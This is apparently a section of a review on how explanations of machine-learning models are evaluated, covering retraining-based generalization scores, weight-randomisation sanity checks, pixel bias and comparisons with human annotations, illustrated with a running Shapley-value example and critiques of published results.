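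*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time, on 32 datasets. Of the paper's five metrics, entropy had the strongest correlation with the number of features, at 0.71. Part of this correlation follows from the formula, because the maximum entropy rises with the number of features, from 1.39 for the smallest dataset (4 features) to 7.48 for the largest (1,776). The correlation is therefore weak evidence that models with more inputs rely on more of them.

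The three explainers also differed on the same data. For the most accurate models, on inputs that every model got wrong, mean entropy was 5.22 for KernelSHAP, 4.97 for LIME and 2.57 for feature ablation, equivalent to about 185, 144 and 13 equally important features. KernelSHAP and LIME each had only 200 altered samples per explanation, too few to determine each feature's weight when there are more than 200 features, so some of the spread may be estimation noise. Feature ablation also scored highest on one of the study's two faithfulness metrics, which suggests that sparseness and faithfulness need not conflict. But that metric favors feature ablation, because both remove features in much the same way.

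### From sparseness to reading effort

Experiments with people are needed to show whether a sparser attribution is easier to use. Bhatt and colleagues cite one such study, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage and colleagues, 2019), but they did not test their own entropy score on readers. They justify the score with the general claim that people cannot process much information at once. That claim supports short explanations, but it does not show that a fall in entropy from 1.13 to 0.45 saves anyone effort. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their metrics to narrow down the explanations that people will evaluate, which makes a user study cheaper but does not replace it.

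Such a study has to measure accuracy as well as speed. Suppose participants see an explanation and must predict the output after x1 is set to zero. With A, they would subtract 3 from 6 and correctly answer 3. With B, they would subtract 5 and answer 1, perhaps sooner, since B has fewer numbers to read. To isolate the effect of length, the researcher should compare A with an accurate short version of it, which gives 3 for x1, 2 for x2 and 1 for everything else. Both lead to the right answer for x1, so a difference in time would come from the length. If the question is about x3, the short version doesn't give its share, so the experiment would measure what readers lose with a shorter list.

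## Generalization across retrained and randomised models

Most of the metrics so far test explanations of one trained network. Generalization tests change the network and compare the explanations before and after. Retraining the network on slightly different data should leave its explanations much the same, while replacing its learned weights with random numbers should change them. Explanation B gets full marks on the first kind of test and none on the second, because its explainer returns (5, 1, 0, 0) for every network. Averaging the two kinds into one generalization score would hide that failure.

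### Training on different parts of the data

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) applies algorithmic stability, an idea from learning theory, to explanations. A training procedure is stable if leaving out one example hardly changes what the network learns. If a network has learned from many pictures that pandas have dark fur around the eyes, a second network trained without one of those pictures should give nearly the same heatmap for that picture. The paper compares only explanations of the same picture, because the panda's position varies between pictures, so two heatmaps can mark different pixels for the same reason.

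Retraining once for every left-out picture would take too long, so they split the data into five parts, called folds, and train five networks, each on four of the folds. Take a picture from fold 1. Network 1 has not seen it and the other four have. The procedure explains the picture with all five networks and measures the distance between network 1's explanation and each of the others:

d = 1 − |ρ|

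where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, the correlation between the two rankings of the features. If both networks classify the picture correctly, the distance goes into a set S₌. If exactly one of them is right, it goes into a set S≠. If both are wrong, it is ignored.

Mean generalizability uses only the pairs in which both networks are right:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance in S₌)

A value near 1 means that the explanations survive retraining. Relative consistency adds the requirement that one explanation should not account for two contradictory predictions, so the distances in S≠ should be larger than those in S₌:

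ReCo = max [ TPR(γ) + TNR(γ) − 1 ], over thresholds γ

TPR(γ) is the share of distances up to γ that come from S₌, and TNR(γ) is the share of distances above γ that come from S≠. A ReCo of 1 means some threshold separates the two sets perfectly.

With the shares defined this way, a single pair can determine the score. Suppose S₌ contains 900 distances and S≠ contains 100, and the two sets are thoroughly mixed, but the largest distance belongs to S≠. A threshold just below that distance gives a score of 900/999 + 1 − 1 = 0.90. The usual definition of balanced accuracy uses the share of each set that lies on the correct side of the threshold, which gives 0.01 here. That definition is probably the better choice for implementing ReCo.

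In the running example, suppose one training run produces f(x) = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3·x4 and another produces g(x) = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3·x4. Both output 6 at (1, 1, 1, 1). The Shapley values are (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) for f and (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5) for g, with a rank correlation of −0.33, so the distance is 0.67 and the MeGe is 0.60. For explainer B, the distance is 0 and the MeGe is 1. Unlike MeGe, ReCo does detect the problem with B, because B's distance is also 0 when the networks contradict each other, so no threshold can separate the two cases. But because ReCo uses the absolute value of ρ, it treats two explanations that rank the features in exactly opposite orders as identical.

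### Results for ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks

Fel and colleagues first checked, on 175 networks, that the two scores, MeGe and ReCo, fall as a network gets worse. They added noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of a network's layers, or trained it with the same share of wrong labels. Both scores dropped further as the share increased. Faithfulness correlation, which they computed on ImageNet for comparison, barely changed, because an explanation can describe a bad network accurately. MeGe and ReCo therefore measure the network and the explainer together.

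The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a standard image network. A 1-Lipschitz network's output cannot change by more than its input does. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, and Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Explainer | Faithfulness correlation, ResNet-18 | MeGe, ResNet-18 | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
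| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

On ResNet-18, the three explainers with high faithfulness also have high ReCo. MeGe matches faithfulness less closely, since integrated gradients and gradient × input score higher on MeGe than the plain gradient despite scoring lower on faithfulness. Fel and colleagues think this is an artefact, because both methods multiply by the input image. If the image dominates the product, two networks' explanations of it will look alike.

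ReCo and MeGe were higher with the 1-Lipschitz networks for every explainer except Grad-CAM++. Accuracy was similar, at 78% ± 4 points, so the improvement did not come from better classifiers. It may have come from the networks' size rather than the 1-Lipschitz constraint, because they had only three convolution layers, far fewer than a ResNet-18. A fair test would train the same small network with and without the constraint.

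The reported MeGe scores are also inconsistent with the metric's definition. The distance d never exceeds 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, yet the table has values of 0.45 and 0.46, and SmoothGrad gets 0.36 on ImageNet. The experiments must have used some other distance or scaling. The ranking of the explainers may well still hold, but the figures can't be reliably compared with MeGe scores from a fresh implementation.

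### Learning to predict explanations

Hanxiao Tan's *The Generalizability of Explanations* tests whether explanations carry over to new images, and does not retrain any classifier. Tan trains a separate network, an autoencoder, to reproduce the explainer's heatmap for each image. The autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and builds the heatmap from that code. It can predict the heatmaps of test images if the heatmaps follow a rule it can learn from the training images, but not if they are erratic.

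The score is the product of learnability and variance proximity. Learnability compares the predicted heatmaps with the real ones by averaging their rank correlation, ordinary correlation and the overlap between their top 25% of pixels. Because a heatmap that never changes is very easy to learn, variance proximity measures how much more alike the predicted heatmaps are within a class than between classes. An explainer like B, which has one heatmap for all classes, gets zero for variance proximity.

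On handwritten digits, random noise scored 0.019. LIME scored 0.031 with 10 altered samples per explanation and 0.536 with 500, as expected, since LIME is known to perform poorly with few samples. Plain gradients scored 0.241 and integrated gradients 0.200. Applying SmoothGrad raised these scores to 0.514 and 0.426. Most of the gain came from the variance proximity factor, which rose from 0.485 to 0.960 for integrated gradients, while learnability rose only from 0.413 to 0.444.

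Fel and colleagues did not find this. In their ImageNet results, SmoothGrad did worse than plain gradients on both MeGe (0.36 against 0.40) and ReCo (0.02 against 0.20). The datasets and networks differ, but the two findings would be compatible even if they were the same. Averaging over noisy copies of an image makes one network's heatmaps more regular, and so easier to predict from the image, but a second network would not necessarily produce the same heatmaps.

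The larger weakness of Tan's test is that its scoring doesn't use the classifier. An edge detector would probably score well, because edges are easy to predict from an image and two images of a 3 have similar edges. Guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps resemble an edge detector's, scored 0.330, the highest of the six gradient-based explainers that don't use smoothing. A high score shows that the heatmaps have a pattern, but the pattern may come from the images alone.

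### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Two good networks can classify a picture for different reasons, but retraining tests assume that their reasons are the same. Suppose that x1 equals x3·x4 in every example of the data. The functions f and g above differ by 2x1 − 2x3·x4, which is zero for all these examples, so their outputs are identical and no accuracy test on the data can tell them apart. Training could produce either function. The Shapley values correctly show that f relies mainly on x1 and g mainly on the product. This difference lowers their MeGe to 0.60, while B gets 1 for ignoring both.

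Lapuschkin and colleagues give a real example in which two classifiers recognised horse pictures accurately, but one used the horse and rider and the other used the source tag. An explainer that gave the same heatmap for both would have hidden the second classifier's fault. Those two classifiers were of different types, whereas Fel and colleagues compare networks of one type trained on overlapping data, so their networks probably have more in common. How much more depends on how many redundant cues the data contain, which MeGe alone cannot reveal.

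Fel and colleagues accept part of this. They describe faithfulness as a check that the explanation reflects the network's strategy, whether or not that strategy is general, and they want MeGe and ReCo interpreted only after that check. A low MeGe for a faithful explainer then indicates that the networks found different reasons in each training run. This should worry a scientist who hopes to learn about protein interactions from the model, since a reason that disappears on retraining may be an accident. It matters much less to a loan applicant, who needs to know what the lender's particular network did.

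One can edit the input to try to find out whether the networks or the explainer caused the explanations to differ. Setting x1 to zero lowers f by 3 and g by only 1, so the explanations should differ. But an input with x1 = 0 and x3·x4 = 1 never occurs in these data, and the networks' behaviour on it may be as arbitrary as in any other removal test.

ReCo also assumes that contradictory predictions need different explanations. An attribution shows which features mattered but not how the network used them. A network that mistakes a wolf for a dog may rely on the muzzle, just as a network that classifies it correctly does. Identical heatmaps would then be correct for both networks, but ReCo would count them as a contradiction.

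### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The model randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues compares heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps computed after its learned weights are replaced with random numbers. It therefore doesn't depend on whether two good networks base their predictions on the same features. In the main version, called a cascade, the tester randomises the output layer, recomputes the heatmap, and repeats this for each layer down to the bottom, keeping the earlier layers randomised. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.

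At each step they compared the new heatmap with the original using four measures. Two are rank correlations, one computed on the raw attributions and one on their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two heatmaps patch by patch. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in each heatmap.

The running example fits this procedure if one treats x1, x2 and the product x3·x4 as the outputs of a first layer, which the top layer adds up with weights 3, 2 and 1. Randomising the top layer might change the weights to 1, 2 and 3, which gives g. Explanation A becomes (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5), and its rank correlation with the old A is −0.33. B fails because it does not change, so its correlation is 1. In the retraining example, the same correlations were a bad result for A and a perfect result for B.

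Among real explainers, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

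A small linear model shows how this can happen. At the input (1, 1, 0, 0), the model 3x1 − 2x2 + x3 + x4 has contributions (3, −2, 0, 0). Replacing the first two weights with random values of −1 and 2 changes the contributions to (−1, 2, 0, 0). The rank correlation between the two sets of contributions is −1, but it is 0.78 for their absolute values, because the two features with value zero contribute nothing under any weights. Images of handwritten digits are mostly zeros, so explanations from any method that multiplies by the input will still show the digit after the weights are randomised.

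Whether integrated gradients fails the randomisation test thus depends on whether the tester keeps the signs of the attributions. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) credits Sundararajan and Taly with pointing out in 2018 that the method passes when the signs are kept. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same pattern on an Inception network, where the rank correlation with signs kept is close to zero from the first randomised layer onwards. If the sign shows whether a feature counts for or against a prediction, dropping it before the comparison discards that information.

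In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. Its gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. Its guided backpropagation heatmaps also differed, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for explanations of a working classifier.

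Heatmaps can follow edges even when the weights are random, and the paper explains why for a single-layer network. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter results around it are positive. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, which changes the gradient regardless of the filter's weights.

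### The random logit test

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) adds a test that does not change the weights. The random logit test compares the heatmap for the correct class's score with the heatmap for the score of another class chosen at random. If the two heatmaps are the same, they cannot show why the network scored one class above the other. If f is the score for one class and g the score for another, A's correlation is again −0.33 and B's is again 1.

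They found that most explainers that alter the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, hardly depended on the later layers of the network. This happens because many of these explainers pass only positive quantities back through the layers. Suppose each layer turns a pair of scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, (1, 0) for one class becomes (14, 13) and (0, 1) for the other becomes (13, 14), so the two classes get almost the same heatmap.

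This test has the advantage of using the same network that people use, but two classes can share evidence. The scores for two breeds of terrier may depend on the same patch of fur. In a network with two classes, where one score is minus the other, the correct attributions differ only in sign, so even a perfect explainer would fail a comparison of absolute values.

### Whether the task decides the result

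Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have determined the outcome of the randomisation test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one both respond to it. Good explanations of the two networks therefore both mark the digit, and the heatmaps are alike without either being wrong. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, because its photographs tend to show one centred object.

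They explain this in causal terms. The test is meant to measure the network's effect on the heatmap, but the task affects both the network, which is trained on it, and the images, which come from it. Isolating the network's effect requires comparing trained and random networks on several tasks, including tasks for which the networks should rely on different image features.

In one such task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of whichever photograph belonged to a chosen group of five classes. The trained network reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided backpropagation heatmaps marked only the espresso, while those of the random network marked both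 photographs. Plain gradients showed the same difference between the two networks.

This result refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. The evidence consists of example heatmaps judged by eye, without similarity scores, and Adebayo and colleagues had warned about that kind of judgement. But the difference between marking one photograph and marking two is easy to see. The drawback, which Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge, is that once guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass, the test no longer gives any reason to prefer one of them.

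### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues asked why guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation do badly on the randomisation test but well on a removal test. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with blurred copies, and both methods clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Five of the paper's six authors, including Binder, helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in the answer, but their arguments can be checked independently and hold up well.

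One argument concerns the measurement. For two patches, SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance + C) / (variance 1 + variance 2 + C)

where C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero, and a low SSIM counts as a good result. An explainer that draws fresh random numbers each time, and never looks at the network, would get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which may be part of the reason that they do so well.

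The other argument is that randomising a network's top layers changes it less than it seems to. If the lower layers ignore a pixel, the whole network ignores it, so a faithful explanation has to give it zero both before and after randomisation. If we add four features that the first layer ignores to the running example, explanation A and its randomised version each gain four zeros. Their rank correlation rises from −0.33 to 0.84, although both are still the exact Shapley values. To get a lower correlation, a tester would have to choose a less faithful explainer.

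Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a random layer receives equal numbers of strong and weak signals, and the strong ones are at least five times as large. By a theorem in the paper, if the strong signals add something positive to a neuron, the chance that the weak ones add more is at most about 6%. Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original ones. The network's output had hardly changed, so an explanation that hardly changed was correct.

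They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but that a larger change does not make one explainer better than another. The 2023 version of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* uses milder wording and warns against over-interpreting the test as a primary criterion. They also suggest comparing only the features to which the lower layers respond, which would bring the correlation back to −0.33 in the example with four added features.

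Neither argument fully defends guided backpropagation. Preserved lower layers explain why its heatmaps do not change in the first steps of the cascade, but Adebayo and colleagues still found no change at the last step, when every layer is random. Either Yona and Greenfeld's argument explains that result, or the method's heatmaps of ordinary photographs mostly show the photograph.

### Repaired versions of the test

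*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) treats the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) as a measure of faithfulness and proposes two repairs. Smooth MPRT deals with noise by explaining 50 slightly noisy copies of the input and averaging the explanations before comparing the original network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom layer up, so that no learned lower layers remain to pass on their old signals.

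Gradient-based explainers looked worse under this version, as Binder and colleagues would predict, because averaging removes the noise that had lowered their similarity. Guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two explainers fell only modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for about a tenth of the gap, and the rest has some other cause.

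Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of heatmaps. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes:

score = [ ξ(e′) − ξ(e) ] / ξ(e)

Here e is the original explanation, e′ is the explanation of the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution values. This entropy differs from the one used by Bhatt and colleagues. ξ is low when most features have about the same value, as in a heatmap that is dark apart from a few bright spots. A random network has no clear reasons for its outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should have higher entropy, and the score should be positive. An explainer that produces pure noise scores about zero, because its output has the same entropy for both networks.

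The histogram records which values occur but not where. With bins fine enough to separate different values, A = (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) has two single values and one pair, as does (1, 2, 1.5, 1.5). Both entropies are 1.04, so A scores 0, and so does B. This is an extreme case, with only four features and a convenient change of weights, and the entropies will rarely match so closely for a heatmap with thousands of pixels. Still, the revised test no longer measures what the original did, which was whether the attributions of particular features change when the network does.

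### Interpreting a failure and a pass

Failing a randomisation test is serious evidence against an explainer if the tester has ruled out other causes. The tester should randomise every layer, check that the network's outputs really changed, keep the signs when comparing heatmaps, and use images that contain more than one thing to look at. If an explainer still returns the same heatmap under these conditions, as B's does, its output does not depend on the network. If one of these conditions is missing, the failure may still matter in practice. A developer who uses guided backpropagation to debug a classifier of ordinary photographs could see much the same heatmaps from a network whose training had failed completely. This makes it a poor tool for that job, even though it works on the espresso and the baboon.

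Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way or is noisy. For example, an explainer that computes the Shapley values and returns them in reverse order gives (0.5, 0.5, 2, 3) for f and (1.5, 1.5, 2, 1) for g. The rank correlation is −0.33, the same as for A, so this explainer passes just as well, although it ranks x4 first and x1 joint last for f.

Researchers sometimes claim more than the randomisation test shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds low similarity between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that the heatmaps mark the regions the model uses. But heatmaps that mark the wrong regions could produce the same result. Supporting the claim would require changing the marked regions and checking whether the trained network's output changes.

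## Objectiveness and agreement with human judgement

The heatmap that marked the source tag on the horse pictures is objective in Zhang and colleagues' sense because it shows what the network used. Other researchers try to make the scoring objective by comparing explanations with regions or words that people have marked as relevant. The heatmap fails by that standard, because people asked to outline the evidence for "horse" would have outlined the animal.

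### Pixel bias

Zhang and colleagues want the size of each attribution to be meaningful, so that a pixel with twice the attribution of another contributes twice as much to the output. They take the Shapley values, with the average pixel value as baseline, as the correct contributions. Estimates from random samples are too noisy to use pixel by pixel, so the metric compares averages over a set S, which contains the pixels with the highest (or the lowest) attributions:

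pixel bias = | mean of φ*(i)/‖φ*‖ − mean of φ(i)/‖φ‖ |, with both means over i in S

Here φ* is the estimated Shapley value, φ is the attribution being tested, and dividing each vector by its norm removes differences of scale. Zhang and colleagues average the result over images, and 0 is the best score. Averaging over S cancels much of the sampling noise. They used 1,000 samples per image for CIFAR-10 and 100 for the larger photographs of Pascal VOC.

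Explanation A has a bias of 0 because it consists of the Shapley values. For B, let S contain only the top feature, x1. After scaling, x1 has an attribution of 5/5.10 = 0.98 and a Shapley value of 3/3.67 = 0.82, so the bias is 0.16.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had a lower bias than DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of the Shapley value, in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered four networks, five sizes of S and both ends of the ranking. LRP was not tested on ResNets because some of their components had no propagation rule. Zhang and colleagues take the result as evidence that the metric does not favour explainers based on the Shapley value, but the result shows only that DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value poorly on these networks. An explainer that computed the exact values with the same baseline would still get a perfect score by construction.

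The metric therefore treats Shapley values as the ground truth. Zhang and colleagues defend this by pointing out that only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties, such as treating interchangeable features equally. But someone who rejects one of the properties, or the baseline, has no reason to accept the score. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients has a bias of 0.29 on its top feature, although its attributions are as defensible as the Shapley values. In the running example, changing the baseline from zero to the typical values (1, 0, 0, 0) raises A's bias from 0 to 0.82.

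Averaging over S also hides errors. The attribution (2, 3, 0.5, 0.5) swaps the contributions of x1 and x2, but its bias over the top two features is 0 because the two errors cancel.

The metric also favours attributions concentrated on very few pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top tenth contains about 102. An explanation that assigns all the attribution to one random pixel has a mean of 1/102, or about 0.01, over its top tenth. If the Shapley values of 102 arbitrary pixels average close to zero, its bias is also about 0.01. On LeNet, a small network, LRP had a bias of 0.042 and DeepSHAP 0.049, so the random-pixel explanation would have a lower bias than both. Part of LRP's lead may therefore come from its heatmaps being more concentrated rather than more accurate.

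### Three companion metrics

Zhang and colleagues add three metrics that also need no human marks. The first tests completeness, though not in the sense of attributions adding up to the output. It masks the pixels with the lowest absolute attributions, up to 5% of the total attribution, and measures how much the network's last convolutional layer changes. If these pixels matter as little as their attributions imply, the layer should hardly change. In the running example, every entry of A is larger than 5% of the total, so nothing is masked. B gives x3 and x4 zero attribution, so both are masked and the product x3·x4 disappears.

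On real networks, most explainers did badly. They scored around 1, meaning that masking changed the layer's activations about as much as a typical image's activations differ from the average. LIME had the best score on nine of the ten networks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor scores to noisy attributions, which scatter the masked pixels over the whole image. LIME rates whole superpixels, so it masks connected patches, and Wang and Wang found that isolated masked areas do more damage than connected ones. The metric may therefore partly measure the shape of the masked areas.

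The second metric covers half of the image and measures how much the attributions in the other half change. Guided backpropagation was the most stable on nine of ten networks. But like the other robustness tests, this one can penalize an explanation for correctly reflecting a change in the model's output. In the running example, covering x4 lowers the true contribution of x3 from 0.5 to 0. A reports this drop correctly and is therefore rated less stable than B, which never changes.

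The third measures how much two explainers disagree:

mutual difference = ‖ φ/‖φ‖ − ψ/‖ψ‖ ‖

where φ and ψ are their attributions for the same image. Identical attributions give 0 and unrelated ones about 1.41. For A and B the difference is 0.43. On AlexNet, LRP and gradient × input differed by 0.83, while LIME and the plain gradient differed by 1.41, so those two had essentially nothing in common. Zhang and colleagues concede that explainers can agree and all be wrong.

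### Scoring against human marks

For images, the simplest comparison with human marks is the pointing game. An explanation scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region a person has marked, and a miss otherwise:

pointing game accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, note that always pointing at the centre of the picture already does well, since that is where the object usually is. They propose two metrics that use more of the heatmap. If the marked region G contains K pixels, then

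relevance mass accuracy = Σ φ(i) over i in G / Σ φ(i) over all i

relevance rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie in G) / K

The first metric requires attributions without negative values. Both metrics avoid a fault of intersection over union (IoU), an older metric that divides the overlap between the heatmap and the marked region by the total area they cover. A network may recognise a dog by its head alone, and IoU then penalises a heatmap for correctly leaving out the rest of the dog.

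For text, DeYoung and colleagues compare the words R that an explainer selects with the words H that people marked:

precision = |R ∩ H| / |R|, recall = |R ∩ H| / |H|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an annotator marks x1 as the relevant feature in the running example. The table also includes C = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4), the explanation that ranks the features in the wrong order. The F1 score is for the single top feature.

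| Metric | A = (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | B = (5, 1, 0, 0) | C = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel bias on the top feature (low is good) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | miss |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A scores best on pixel bias and B scores best on relevance mass, so the winner depends on which reading of objectiveness is used. A scores lower on relevance mass because it assigns the correct relevance to x2, x3 and x4, which the annotator did not mark. C scores poorly on both measures because x1 matters more than x4 both in the model and in the annotator's judgement.

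### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should not use human judgement to evaluate faithfulness. People do not know how the model reached its output, so their approval can only measure plausibility. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, show with a thought experiment that the two properties can vary independently. They start with an explanation that is both faithful and plausible, then replace the model with one that works differently. The unchanged explanation is just as plausible but no longer faithful.

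For example, we can replace the model with f(x) = 10·x4 while the annotator, who has not looked inside it, keeps marking x1. Explainer B still has a relevance mass of 0.83, while the correct attribution, (0, 0, 0, 10), has a relevance mass of 0.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) lists using human explanations as ground truth among the common reasoning errors in the field. One example compares heatmaps for a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". Readers know that "used to be" turns the praise into a complaint, so they prefer the heatmap that shows this, but that heatmap is wrong if the network classified the review as negative for another reason. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias, because viewers who see the expected object highlighted conclude that the explainer works. It still describes comparison with human judgement as useful for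 debugging.

Using relevance mass to test the network makes sense if the explainer has already passed tests of faithfulness. A low score then indicates that the network relies on something people consider irrelevant, such as the source tag. Without those earlier tests, a low score could come from a fault in either the explainer or the network.

Arras and colleagues tried to remove the ambiguity by building images in which the human marks and the network's evidence should coincide. Their benchmark has 10,000 computer-generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 geometric objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about the scenes, and the marks cover the objects each question concerns. There are 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing, counting or locating several. The background carries no information, whereas in ordinary photographs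 a classifier may recognise a cow partly by the grass, or detect sheep in an empty green landscape.

The questions also reveal explainers that ignore the network. An edge detector would produce the same heatmap for two questions about the same scene, so it cannot score well on both when their target objects differ. The images are unaltered, which avoids the out-of-distribution problems of removal metrics.

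Even so, the marks show what the question is about, which may not match what the network computed. To find the colour of the only large sphere, a network may have to examine the other objects to rule them out. A faithful heatmap would then assign some relevance outside the marked region, which relevance mass would count as an error. Arras and colleagues assume only that most of the relevance lies on the target. This is more cautious than requiring all of it to lie there, but it is still an assumption about how the network works.

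Human judgement still matters. An explanation's quality depends on its reader, as Schuff and colleagues stress, and people will stop using even accurate explanations if they dislike them. If agreement with human marks predicted how much people benefit from an explanation, it would be an easy substitute for a user study, even if it did not measure faithfulness.

### Do localisation scores predict human accuracy?

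*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's labels. Each of 320 lay participants saw an image, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. Others saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, which highlights whatever stands out and never uses the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label.

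The table gives the mean accuracy of the participants, in per cent. A third of the images had been altered to fool the classifier.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

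The differences between the three kinds of heatmap on ImageNet were not statistically significant, so knowing which regions the classifier used gave no measurable advantage over knowing where the most conspicuous object was. On dog breeds, participants did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations tended to make people accept the classifier's label, and a heatmap of a dog's body does little to help a layperson distinguish breeds.

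They then correlated three localisation scores with the participants' accuracy, using Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation on 150 correctly classified images from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation, which counts a heatmap as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5. All other correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

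The study's design limited how strong these correlations could be. Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed only two participants for each pairing of image and explanation, so accuracy for an image could be only 0%, 50% or 100% with two participants. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The classifier had also labelled every image correctly, so the right answer was always to accept the label. A misplaced heatmap might be most useful as a warning that the label is wrong, which this comparison could not detect. The study therefore gives good evidence that the heatmaps helped little in this task, but weaker evidence that localisation scores are unrelated to usefulness in general.

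### When people and networks see the same masked images

*More Than Words* (2021) distinguishes two popular ways to measure the benefit of an explanation. In a simulatability test, people use the explanation to predict the model's output. In an annotation test, they use it to find the true label. An explanation of a bad model could score well on simulatability and badly on annotation, because it would help people predict the model's mistakes.

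*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) reports an annotation test with 62 people. Participants saw only the pixels that an explainer ranked highest in photographs of happy and angry faces, starting with 5% of the image and increasing to 60%. They named the emotion or answered that they didn't know. For the automatic score, Biessmann and Refiano fed the same kind of masked images to the emotion classifier and measured its performance.

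The participants' accuracy gave a clear ranking, with guided backpropagation first, LRP second and the plain gradient last. The classifier's accuracy gave no stable ranking, and the gradient did best at some mask sizes. Biessmann and Refiano conclude that automatic metrics do not represent what matters to people.

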